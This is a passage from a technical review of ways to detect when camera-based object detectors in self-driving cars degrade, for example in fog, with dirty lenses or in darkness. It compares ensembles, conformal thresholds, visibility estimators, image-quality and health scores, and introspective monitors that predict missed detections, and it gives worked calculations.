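Another approach is to run several versions of a detector on the same image and treat differences between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. An ensemble uses separately trained networks. Dropout sampling runs one network several times, switching off a random selection of its internal connections each time so that the outputs vary.

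*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on clear street scenes and on the same scenes with artificial fog. The fog had an optical range of 150 m, which leaves a car at 50 m with 37% of its contrast. Each method produced five sets of boxes and grouped those that overlapped. The final confidence was the group's highest score multiplied by the share of the five sets that contained the object. If only two sets contained a cyclist and the higher score was 0.80, the final confidence was 0.32.

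| Method | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog | mAP, clear | mAP, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 11.8% | 17.1% | 37.8% | 26.1% |
| Dropout sampling | 10.9% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| Ensemble | 9.8% | 12.1% | 38.8% | 26.4% |

In fog, the ensemble brought the calibration error almost back to the single detector's clear-weather level but recovered hardly any of the lost mAP. When all five versions miss an object, there are no detections to group and so no disagreement to measure. The five versions also shared the part of the network that first processes the image, which makes them more likely to miss the same objects. Even completely separate networks can fail together, as all five did in the road test by Vassilev and colleagues.

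Ensembles and dropout don't always improve calibration either. On ordinary scenes, Beemelmanns and colleagues found slightly higher calibration errors with an ensemble (9.1%) and dropout (9.5%) than with the single detector (8.6%). The ensemble also cut mAP from 38.3% to 33.2%. They attribute this to crowded scenes with many small objects, such as traffic cones, where the grouping step merged neighbouring boxes.

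Running several versions also takes time. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the part of the detector that produces the boxes took 10.7 milliseconds normally, 18.4 with dropout sampling and 53.4 with the ensemble. Their own method, which runs five groups of object queries through a single network at once, matched dropout's speed and came close to its results in fog.

### A threshold with a guarantee

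Conformal risk control deals with misses directly. Instead of correcting the scores, it uses labelled images to choose a threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects within a budget α. For n calibration images from weather condition b, the formula is:

τ̂(b) = max { τ : (n/(n+1)) · R̂(τ; b) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α }

R̂(τ; b) is the average share of objects missed at threshold τ. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies the inequality, because a higher threshold lets in fewer false detections. The added 1/(n+1) allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the measured miss rate may be at most 19.2%.

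The guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. It also applies only to the average over many images, so a single image can exceed the budget by a wide margin.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* applied the method to YOLOv8x, a detector trained on general photographs rather than driving scenes. On DAWN's images, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all weather, which exceeded the 20% limit. With a separate threshold for each weather condition, it missed about 19% in every condition and made 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

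Night driving was much harder. With a threshold set on clear-day images from BDD100K, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Thresholds set for each night condition brought misses back to the 20% budget, but produced 43–117 false detections per image, more than a planning system could reasonably brake for. The guarantee does not limit false detections, so a detector can meet it by accepting almost anything and still be unusable.

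Using separate thresholds also requires information about the current weather. The camera-only weather estimators in the study could not isolate fog, so the vehicle would need to get that information from another source. Using the wrong condition's threshold breaks the guarantee, just as the clear-day threshold did at night. No threshold can meet a 10% budget if the detector produces no box for 11–18% of objects.

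The study then replaces the miss budget with λ, the number of false detections the user would accept to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability p that each box is real, and the system keeps the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 10, this threshold is 9.1%. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes near the threshold were real, so the estimates were too low. Distribution shift can make a detector underconfident as well as overconfident.

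The system can also use the probabilities to estimate how many false detections it makes without labels, by adding up 1 − p over the boxes it keeps. Ten boxes at 0.9 imply about one false detection. Adding up p over the discarded boxes would estimate how many real objects the cut removed. But neither sum can include an object for which the detector never produced a box.

### A written explanation as an alarm

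Some newer driving models produce a written explanation along with their planned path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in the explanation could reveal that the camera image had become unreliable. They ran Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on clean images from 1,996 driving scenes and on eight altered versions of each scene with added noise, fog, darkness or brightness.

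Any change in the explanation's wording counted as an alarm. A case counted as unsafe if the planned path differed from the clean-image path by more than 5 m. The two paths differed by an average of 21.8 m when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 m when it stayed the same.

| Disturbance | Unsafe cases that raised an alarm | False alarms among safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 78.7% | 4.1% |
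| Severe noise | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Darkness | 63.5% | 12.8% |

The alarm was least useful in the worst conditions. In heavy fog, 47.3% of the 1,996 scenes were unsafe by this definition, and the alarm missed 40% of them, or nearly 380 scenes. In one failure under severe noise, the model's instruction changed from "keep a distance from the vehicle ahead" to "keep driving", on the grounds that nothing needed attention. The wording was as firm as it had been for the clean image, so a reader who saw only the second explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

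The test needs a clean version of each foggy image for comparison, which a car on the road doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next, or training a small model to recognise explanations that tend to accompany bad paths, but they tested neither. Fog that thickens gradually might not cause the sudden change that the first idea relies on. The model used in the test also took 8–15 seconds per scene on a data-centre processor, which is far too slow for driving.

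The 5 m limit applies to the combined difference over all 64 points of the path, so a shift of only 0.63 m at every point would reach it. Even under severe noise, the average distance between the planned path and the one the car had actually driven rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 m. The results therefore show that changed explanations go with changed plans, but not how many of those changes would have caused a crash.

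### What average confidence can show

A detector's confidence does respond to bad conditions, as it did in simulator tests by Vassilev and colleagues. Studies of image-based health scores and of introspection therefore use it as a baseline.

The best evidence that falling confidence can reveal falling accuracy comes from classifiers, which label whole images. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi, 2021) estimated accuracy on new, unlabelled images from the change in average confidence. The simplest version subtracts the drop in confidence from the earlier accuracy, so a classifier that was 90% accurate on familiar images, and whose average confidence has since fallen from 0.94 to 0.80, should now be about 76% accurate. The method worked across a variety of shifts in the images and cut the estimation error by more than 46% on several realistic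 collections. It can work even if the classifier is always overconfident, as long as the overconfidence stays about the same.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images by counting how many of its confidence scores exceed a threshold. If the classifier is 90% accurate on labelled images, the method sets the threshold so that 90% of those images exceed it. If only 70% of new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The paper also explains that no such method can work for every kind of shift in the data, because the same unlabelled images could have different correct labels. The estimate therefore always depends on an assumption about what has changed.

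Later work adapts these estimates to harder tasks. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) first corrects the scores separately for each class, because a common class can otherwise hide poor results on a rare one. *LanePerf* (2025) uses average confidence and its variants as baselines for estimating how well a camera system finds lane markings.

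*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based methods underestimated the error rate of radar detectors. Comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in the training labels gave better results, but this comparison can miss errors that leave the overall mix unchanged. It would also be harder to apply to road traffic, where the mix of cars, cyclists and pedestrians changes from street to street.

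A classifier gives an answer for every image, so a hard image lowers its average confidence. A camera detector can miss a hard object entirely, and its average then covers only the easier objects it found. Counting boxes would help, because a drop from ten detected cars to three would show up in the count. But a quiet road also produces few boxes, and traffic thins out in fog. On a busy road, a fall in both the count and the confidence scores over several minutes could be a reason to slow down. Neither measure would reveal that the detector had missed a single pedestrian in an otherwise normal scene.

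## Can the loss be read from the image itself?

Average confidence and box counts both depend on what the detector finds. A monitor that examines the camera image directly still has input when the detector reports nothing. Visibility estimators calculate how far the camera can see through fog, lens-blockage classifiers detect dirt and water on the glass, and image-quality scores rate the whole image.

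### Visibility distance

One of the earliest methods for a moving car measures how contrast fades along the road. Pomerleau (1997), in *Visibility Estimation from a Moving Vehicle Using the RALPH Vision System*, described a camera system that tracked the lane and compared the contrast of consistent road features at several distances. In its simplest form, the calculation needs two measurements and Koschmieder's law. If a lane marking differs from the asphalt by ΔI₁ at distance d₁ and by ΔI₂ at a greater distance d₂, then

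β = ln(ΔI₁/ΔI₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

and the optical range is about 3/β. Suppose the marking is 33 levels brighter than the asphalt at 20 m and 18 levels brighter at 40 m. Then β is 0.030 per metre and the range is about 99 m. If noise turned the 18 into a 20, the estimate would be 120 m. The method doesn't need the marking's brightness in clear air, but it assumes that the paint and the asphalt look the same at both distances. Worn paint or a wet patch would upset it.

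*Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy and piecewise stationary time series* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes several later approaches. One finds the most distant object on the road surface that still has 5% contrast and takes its distance from a depth map. Another measures the brightness of the road from the bottom of the image up towards the horizon. In fog the road gets paler with distance, first at an increasing rate and then at a decreasing one, and this method estimates the fog's density from the point where the brightness changes fastest.

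On a flat road, a point u pixels below the horizon is at a distance of λ/u, where λ depends on the camera's height and focal length. Combined with Koschmieder's law, this means that the road's brightness in the image changes fastest at a distance of 2/β, and the optical range is 1.5 times that distance. With a λ of 1,500 and a range of 100 m, that point is 67 m away and 22.5 pixels below the horizon. If the car pitched and the software placed the horizon 3 pixels too low, the estimated range would rise to 115 m. Ding and colleagues point out that a single-image method of this kind needs the sky and a flat, uniform road in view, which traffic often prevents.

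Their own method follows landmarks through a sequence of stereo images. As the car approaches a landmark such as a tree, the system records its brightness at several known distances. It then finds the values of fog density, horizon brightness and each landmark's clear-air brightness that best fit the measurements. On three sets of artificial fog with ranges of 30–80 m, the root-mean-square error in β was 9–21%, compared with 17–28% for an improved version of an earlier method. With a 20% error in β, a true range of 100 m would be estimated as 83 or 125 m.

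The method relies on other software to track the landmarks. In one simulated town with a range of 30 m, that software lost its position and produced no usable measurements, so the researchers left the case out of their results. An estimator like this can stop working in the densest fog, so a monitor would have to treat a missing estimate as an alarm. Ding and colleagues also recorded more than 40 minutes of driving in real fog, where their method separated thin fog from thick fog better than the alternatives. They sorted the recordings into thin and thick by eye because they had no way to measure the fog's density on an open road.

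Cheng and colleagues had a clear-day reference for real fog, but only for fixed cameras beside a Chinese expressway. Their method calculates the entropy of the road surface, a measure of disorder in its brightness values, and divides it by the entropy of the same surface on a clear day. They fitted this ratio to the visibility that 36 people judged from the videos, and 99.14% of the resulting estimates were within 10% of those judgements. To use this method, a car would need a clear-day reference for every stretch of road it drove on.

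A neural network can estimate visibility from one image without such a reference. You, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *DMRVisNet*, trained a network to estimate the distance D and the transmission T for every pixel, and then calculated visibility as

V = ln(0.05) · D / ln(T)

A pixel at 50 m with a transmission of 0.22 gives a visibility of 99 m. Each pixel has its own value, so the result can show that fog is thicker on one side of the road.

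The training and test images came from 100 simulated city scenes, each with 30 densities of artificial fog and visibilities between 10 and 1,000 m. On 300 test images, the mean error was 17%, and 68.3% of the estimates fell into the correct one of five visibility bands. A network that estimated visibility directly, without the formula, had a mean error of 21% and chose the correct band 55.3% of the time. The lowest band covers everything below 200 m, so the band score doesn't show whether the network can tell 50 m from 150 m, a difference that can decide whether a car at motorway speed can stop in time. You et al. also ran the network on real foggy photographs, but had no measured visibilities to check the results against.

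Fog looks different at night because the light it scatters comes from headlamps and street lamps instead of daylight, so daytime estimators don't transfer to night scenes. *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog* describes a method for estimating the density of night fog with an onboard camera and evaluates it on real video with reference sensors.

Visibility in metres is easy to compare with a stopping distance. However, its definition uses a 5% contrast limit, below which a person can no longer recognise a dark object against the sky, and detectors differ in how much contrast they need.

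### Dirt, drops and blockage

Some monitors detect only dirt and water on the glass, which washing can remove. Research on these monitors has concentrated on surround-view cameras. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of driving images from fisheye cameras, explains that surround-view cameras are usually exposed to the weather, while the front camera sits behind the windscreen.

WoodScape divides dirt into two classes. Opaque dirt, typically mud or dust, hides what is behind it, while transparent dirt, typically water or ice, distorts it. One image can contain both, and water often produces opaque regions too. A small network trained to recognise the two classes reached a precision of 84.5%.

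*SoilingNet* (2019) suggests using the result to start a cleaning system, reduce the confidence of the camera's output, or turn off some of the software that depends on the camera. Turning off all of that software whenever there is any dirt on the lens is the simplest policy, but parts of the image may still be usable. False alarms use up cleaning water, which the owner has to refill.

A monitor that locates the dirt can avoid some of these shutdowns. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile is dirty, which takes less computation than labelling every pixel. Suppose mud covers 80% of each of two tiles in a sixteen-tile image. The average coverage is 10%, but if those two tiles show the lane beside the car, the camera is useless for changing lanes.

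Training such a classifier takes many pictures of dirty lenses, which are slow to collect and label. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) produces artificial dirt with a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) built a broader monitor as part of a system that shares sensor data between vehicles and roadside equipment. A classifier identifies the kind of fault in the raw camera image, such as bad weather, dirt, ice, condensation or a permanent defect in the image sensor. The researchers first repeatedly heated and cooled cameras to look for gradual ageing. They found no significant loss of sharpness, so they concentrated on faults that affect the image immediately. They trained the classifier on recordings from these tests and public driving images, and created the rarer faults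 physically.

The researchers compared four classifiers. ConvNeXt was the most accurate at 97.2%, the source of the paper's headline figure of over 97%. They chose MViT instead, which scored 96.7% but worked better on unfamiliar datasets. It takes 10 milliseconds per image. The accuracy figure combines missed alarms and false alarms, and false alarms add up quickly on a moving vehicle. If a monitor wrongly flagged 3% of clean images and checked ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every three seconds unless it waited for several bad images in a row.

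In a separate road test, Wan and colleagues measured how lens damage and blockage affect a YOLO detector.

| Lens | Samples | F1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Broken | 50 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The leaf cut mAP by more than half. The samples are small and none of the three conditions is fog, but the test confirms that faults of the kind the classifier recognises can seriously impair detection. It doesn't show how well the classifier's output predicts the size of the loss, because the researchers didn't compare the two on the same images.

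### Image-quality scores

General image-quality scores come from research on photographs and video and are meant to predict how good a picture looks to people. A car has no clean copy of the current scene, so it must use "no-reference" scores, which need only the image. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* outlines the best-known ones. BRISQUE measures how far an image departs from the usual statistics of natural photographs and relates the departure to human ratings. NIQE compares the image's statistics with those of a reference collection and needs no ratings. PIQE needs neither ratings nor a reference collection.

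These scores predict detection poorly. In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) applied ten types of degradation, including fog and darkness, to 10,000 images and recorded how 75 vision models responded. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each quality score ranked the images by the effect on the models. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For object detection, seven scores designed for human vision reached 0.32 to 0.53. The best of them need a clean copy of the image for comparison, while the two no-reference scores reached 0.45 and 0.46.

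A network trained on the models' responses reached a correlation of 0.81, so quality scores work much better when they are trained on detectors' responses instead of human judgments. That figure partly reflects whether the detectors' output changed at all, and the correlation for accuracy against the true labels was 0.74. Fog was the hardest degradation for the network to score, with a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.73 for darkness and 0.88 for noise.

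The degradation monitor in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* learns what is normal from the detector's training images. It measures twelve simple properties of each image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A normalising flow, a network that learns how likely each combination of values is, then gives the image a likelihood score L, which is low when the combination was rare in training.

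The researchers used L to set the detector's confidence threshold:

threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 · (L − 33)) + ½, up to a maximum of 0.7

An image with an L of 40 gets the maximum threshold of 0.7, one with an L of 33 gets 0.5, and one with an L of 25 gets 0.08. On images with low likelihood, the detector missed more pedestrians, but its precision stayed high. Lowering the threshold for these images modestly raised YOLO's average recall, from 0.428 to 0.474, and reduced its precision from 0.996 to 0.984.

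L measures how unusual an image is, not how degraded it is. Images from the CARLA simulator scored far below real ones because simulated images have different statistics. Conversely, a dark street will score as normal if the training collection contains many dark streets, even if the detector performs badly there.

### A camera health index

Aher designed a score specifically for driving cameras. A neural network examines a single image and estimates the severity of twelve kinds of degradation, each from 0 to 1. The Global Sensor Health Index, H, combines them:

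H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

Here s is the estimated severity of one kind of degradation and w is its risk weight. A camera with no degradation has an H of 1. Aher classes the camera as healthy when H is 0.9 or above, degraded from 0.6 up to 0.9, and critical below 0.6, and stresses that these limits need adjusting for each vehicle.

Fog has a weight of 1.30, so at a severity of 0.3 it gives an H of 0.7^1.30, or 0.63, and the camera is degraded. Adding low light at a severity of 0.2, also with a weight of 1.30, multiplies this by 0.8^1.30, or 0.75. H falls to 0.47, which is critical. Because the index multiplies its twelve terms instead of averaging them, the other eleven can't offset one severe problem. Lens blockage has the highest weight, 1.84, and makes the camera critical by itself at a severity of 0.3.

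No driving dataset labels its images with severities like these, so Aher created the training data from clean KITTI images. The software picks a kind of degradation and a random severity, alters the image and calculates the correct H from the formula. Some images get two degradations and some stay clean. For fog, the software estimates the distance to each part of the scene and makes distant parts paler. The finished monitor uses only the camera image and runs in 2.3 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor.

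On altered KITTI images, the network's estimate of H was off by 0.064 on average. This error measures how closely the network reproduces the value Aher's formula assigns. It doesn't show whether a camera with an H of 0.63 is safer to use than one with an H of 0.47, because that depends on the formula's weights, which Aher chose by judgement.

Aher also tested the monitor on DAWN's real images without further training. It identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each kind of weather) of 84.2%, which is good for a network trained only on artificial weather. But identifying the weather is easier than judging whether a detector still works well in it, and DAWN has no clear-weather images, so the test could not measure false alarms.

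### How early is the alarm?

To measure lead time, Aher increased the severity of each degradation from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran the detector YOLOv8n on the altered images. The alarm came when H fell below 0.8. Aher counted the detector as failed once its mAP was more than 20% below its value on clean images. Lead time is the difference in severity between the alarm and the failure.

The table adds the severity at which the formula alone would bring H down to 0.8, assuming that the network estimates severity perfectly.

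| Degradation | Weight | Severity at which H = 0.8 | Lead time | Correlation of H with mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Compression | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Lens blockage | 1.84 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
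| Defocus | 1.54 | 0.13 | no failure | −0.91 |
| Glare | 1.65 | 0.13 | no failure | 0.89 |
| Vignetting (dark corners) | 0.77 | 0.25 | no failure | 0.75 |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | 0.19 | no failure | 0.73 |
| Exposure shift | 0.95 | 0.21 | no failure | 0.90 |

The detector failed in seven of the twelve types, and the alarm came before the failure in all seven, with a mean lead time of 0.47. The alarm also came in the other five types, where the detector never failed even at full severity, so those alarms were false by Aher's definition of failure.

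Part of the lead time comes from the choice of weights. With a weight of 1.30, the fog alarm sounds at a severity of about 0.16, whatever the detector does. Doubling the weight would move the alarm to 0.08 and lengthen the lead time without making the network better at recognising fog. It would also produce more false alarms, because fog doesn't always keep getting thicker. If the fog settled at a severity of 0.4, the alarm would sound although the detector was still some way from failing.

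The network may raise an alarm even earlier than the formula implies. A lead time of 0.90 for compression requires an alarm at a severity of 0.1 or below, but the formula doesn't reach 0.8 until severity 0.25. Aher also tested alarm thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. According to the formula, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 should shorten the mean lead time by nearly 0.2, but it fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. Aher takes this as evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold. The same pattern would also appear if the network's score dropped steeply at the first trace of any degradation. Aher doesn't report a false-alarm rate on clean images, which would help settle the question.

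Converting severity units into seconds also requires knowing how fast conditions change. A lead of 0.50 could last ten minutes as fog thickens in a valley. It would last about a second for a car travelling at 110 km/h into a fog bank that reaches full density within 60 m.

Aher compared the index with five other signals on the degradations that made the detector fail.

| Signal | Correlation with mAP | Mean lead time |
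|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.59 | no early warning |
| NIQE | 0.73 | no early warning |
| PIQE | 0.72 | no early warning |
| Average detector confidence | 0.90 | no early warning |
| Feature distance from clean images | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Health index | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Feature distance uses a network trained on general photographs to measure how far an image's features are from those of clean KITTI images. It needs no examples of degradation, so its lead time of 0.19 shows that a monitor can give some warning without training on particular kinds of weather.

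Average confidence followed mAP almost as closely as the index did. The index's advantage is less clear than it appears in the table, because its correlations for the seven types have a median of 0.95 but a mean of only 0.83. Confidence gave no early warning at the chosen threshold, but a stricter threshold would make any of these signals raise an alarm sooner. A fair comparison of lead times would set each signal's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.

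### Image quality and detector performance

The correlations for defocus and lens blockage show that detection doesn't always get worse when image quality does. As Aher increased the defocus, H fell, but the detector's mAP tended to rise slightly. Blocking the lens lowered H sharply, while mAP often changed little because the blockage didn't cover any labelled objects.

A drop of water can make a detector miss a pedestrian behind it but may have no effect over the sky, and a score for the whole image can't distinguish the two cases. Aher's network therefore also produces a map of unreliable regions, and averaging the map inside a detector's box gives a reliability score for that object. A missed pedestrian has no box, but the map could still mark the area as unreliable, so the planning software could treat it as unknown instead of empty.

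Even a perfect map of the degradation would not show how it affects a particular detector. An image-only score is the same for every detector, although detectors differ in what they tolerate. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that "perceptual quality is not detector behavior". The trained score from Wang and colleagues has this limit too, because its training labels average the responses of many models.

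*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) builds its monitor from the detector's internal features. The monitor distinguished clean images from the most degraded ones with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with at most 0.78 for the detector's raw confidence. It also did better than perceptual quality scores. At the mildest level of degradation, its AUROC was still above 0.88. But a monitor can score well on this test by recognising any degraded image, including those on which the detector still works well.

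## Can a detector's internal activity reveal its misses?

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box or confidence score for them, but it has still processed the part of the image where they stood. An introspective monitor checks that processing for signs of the miss. It learns from examples of the detector's own errors rather than measuring how degraded the image is.

A detector processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels. The numbers in a channel are called activations, and they measure how strongly a certain pattern appears at each position. Early layers respond to fine detail, and later layers respond to larger structures such as vehicles. A car in fog may produce weak activations even when its final score is too low for the detector to output a box.

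Building the monitor takes four steps:

1. Train the detector, then freeze it so that the same image always produces the same activations.
2. Run it on labelled images that it did not train on.
3. Compare its boxes with the hand-drawn ones, and mark each frame in which it missed an object as an error frame.
4. Train a small second network to predict that mark from the activations.

On the road, the second network uses only activations that the detector already computes, so it needs no labels. After a detector update, engineers have to repeat the last three steps.

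### How the method developed

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, 2020) credit a 2007 thesis on robots that mapped underground spaces with bringing introspection to robotics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, 2014) proposed a general design in which a separate "alert" predicts whether a vision system will fail on an input. Daftry and colleagues applied a similar method to a small drone in 2016.

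*Failing to Learn* (2017), by Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, studied missed objects in driving. Detectors at the time produced many more misses than false detections. Test drivers also noticed false detections more easily, because the car would stop or swerve for no reason. The paper's method used hand-picked signals, such as the confidence and overlap of the reported boxes. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, used a detector's internal features to find missed traffic signs.

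Rahman and colleagues tried to predict the quality of the detector's whole output for each frame. They calculated Faster R-CNN's mAP frame by frame and labelled the lowest-scoring frames as failures. They then trained a classifier to recognise these frames from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of the backbone, the part of the detector that first processes the image. With the smaller of two backbones, the classifier's AUROC was 0.90 on KITTI and 0.82 on BDD100K.

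Part of the KITTI result could reflect how busy the street was. The number of boxes alone had an AUROC of 0.13, and reversing that score would have given 0.87. With the larger backbone, the reversed count would have reached 0.89, higher than the trained monitor's 0.85. On BDD100K it would have reached only about 0.63.

Per-frame mAP can also jump between nearly identical frames, which causes false alarms. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), the same researchers therefore predicted mAP over ten frames, using every layer of the backbone. With Faster R-CNN, their monitor caught 95% of the bad ten-frame windows, with false alarms on 5–13% of the good ones. These rates are unusually low, but at least one is inconsistent with the paper's other results. Catching 95% with 6.4% false alarms requires an AUROC of at least 0.89, but the reported AUROC for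 that case is 0.87.

Later researchers replaced mAP labels with labels based on misses. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, explain that averaging over classes can hide a missed object. Suppose a detector finds all ten vehicles in a frame but only one of two pedestrians, with no false detections. Its average precision is 1.0 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians, so its mAP is 0.75. With a failure threshold of 0.4, the value used for the ten-frame windows, this frame would count as a success, but a label based on misses would mark it as an error.

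However, the new label is positive more often in crowded scenes. If a detector misses each object with 5% probability, independently of the others, a frame with two objects has a 10% chance of containing a miss, and a frame with twenty has a 64% chance. A monitor can therefore score well partly by recognising crowded scenes.

### Layer Feature Attention

Earlier introspection methods mostly used a single backbone layer, usually the last. Layer Feature Attention (LFA), Keser and Knoll's method, combines all four stages of ResNet-50, a common backbone. It averages each channel over the image, which leaves four lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. Trained projections convert the lists to the same length. A small transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each of its inputs, then combines them into a summary, from which the final layers predict whether the frame contains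 a miss. The weight of input i is

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a learned measure of that input's relevance to the summary.

The averaging keeps the monitor small, at 1.8 million parameters, and the monitor runs in under a millisecond. But the averaging also discards position. If a pedestrian fills one cell of a 20-by-20 grid, a change in that cell moves the channel's average by only 1/400 as much. The monitor may therefore depend more on the general character of the scene than on signs of one missed pedestrian.

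Keser and Knoll tested LFA with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. On KITTI, they used 60% of the labelled images to train the detector, 20% to train the monitor and 20% to test it. On BDD100K, they used the official split. They grouped objects into vehicles and people, and counted an object as missed if no box of the right class overlapped it by at least 50%.

The table compares LFA with three baselines. One uses only the detector's confidence scores, another uses the last backbone layer, and the third uses that layer after suppressing its weaker activations. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of error frames for which the monitor raised no alarm.

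| Images and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Last layer, weak activations suppressed | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854; 18.1% | 0.891; 6.0% | 0.887; 6.0% | 0.912; 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735; 31.3% | 0.793; 19.9% | 0.772; 45.6% | 0.842; 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798; 41.9% | 0.774; 33.3% | 0.770; 38.8% | 0.805; 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701; 16.5% | 0.697; 4.2% | 0.699; 6.8% | 0.716; 3.1% |

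LFA had the highest AUROC in all four cases, but internal activity is not always much more informative than confidence scores. LFA's lead over confidence scores was 0.107 with Faster R-CNN on KITTI but only 0.007 with DETR on BDD100K. On BDD100K, the more varied dataset, confidence scores had a higher AUROC than both last-layer methods.

The missed-alarm rates are harder to compare because they depend on each monitor's threshold. With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the error frames and the last-layer monitor missed only 6%, although LFA had the higher AUROC. A different threshold could have reversed that order.

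Faster R-CNN on BDD100K shows why a low missed-alarm rate isn't enough. LFA missed only 3.1% of the error frames there, its best result, but its AUROC of 0.716 was its worst. Its F1 was 0.805. If that F1 refers to error frames, the precision P of the alarms follows from F1 and the recall R, which is 0.969:

P = F1·R / (2R − F1) = 0.69

Nearly a third of the alarms were then false. If the curve of correct alarms against false alarms has the usual bowed shape, the AUROC implies that the monitor raised an alarm on at least 1 + R − 2 × AUROC, or 54%, of the frames without a miss. Together, these figures imply that 55–70% of all frames contained a miss and that the monitor raised an alarm on more than three quarters of all frames, so a car that slowed down for every alarm would rarely drive at normal speed.

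The F1 may be defined differently, though. For the last-layer monitor with DETR on KITTI, the same calculation implies that over 80% of the frames contained a miss, but Keser and Knoll attribute the monitor's result to DETR's accuracy, which they say left fewer error frames. Reporting the number of false alarms would resolve this.

Using several layers helped even without learned weights. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a plain average of the four stages had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.842 for LFA and 0.793 for the last layer alone. The most useful stage varied by dataset. The second stage received half the weight on KITTI, while the third received 67% on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll suggest that later layers are more dependable when weather and lighting vary, but they didn't test the monitor separately in each kind of weather.

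### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Labelled errors are scarce for rare conditions such as dense fog, but out-of-distribution detection doesn't need them. It learns what familiar data look like and flags anything that doesn't fit.

One approach stores the features of familiar images and measures how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours. Another tries to reconstruct the features. It finds the main directions in which familiar features vary and rebuilds each new feature vector f from those directions alone. If the columns of a matrix V hold the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the reconstruction error for centred features is

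r = ‖f − VVᵀf‖

Familiar images leave a small error, while an unfamiliar image may vary in directions that V doesn't contain.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* adapts the distance approach to image degradation. It trains a small network to place images with the same mix of degradations close together, then measures how far a new image is from the average clean one. The score is 1 − z·μ, where z represents the new image and μ the clean average, both scaled to length 1. On two datasets of real driving images, this score separated dense fog from normal weather with AUROCs of 0.774 and 0.910. Adding artificial weather to the network's training raised the AUROCs to 0.815 and 0.973. The paper states that the distance doesn't estimate whether the detector is correct.

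*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, makes the distinction precise. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that the model handles correctly:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor raises an alarm for exactly the inputs outside D. Two detectors trained on the same images have the same familiar data but usually different scopes.

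Detectors miss many objects in ordinary images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested three measures of unfamiliarity on everyday photographs in which the detector YOLOv8 either found every person or missed at least one. All three measures used the detector's features, and their AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. The paper's own monitor, trained on labelled misses, reached 0.93.

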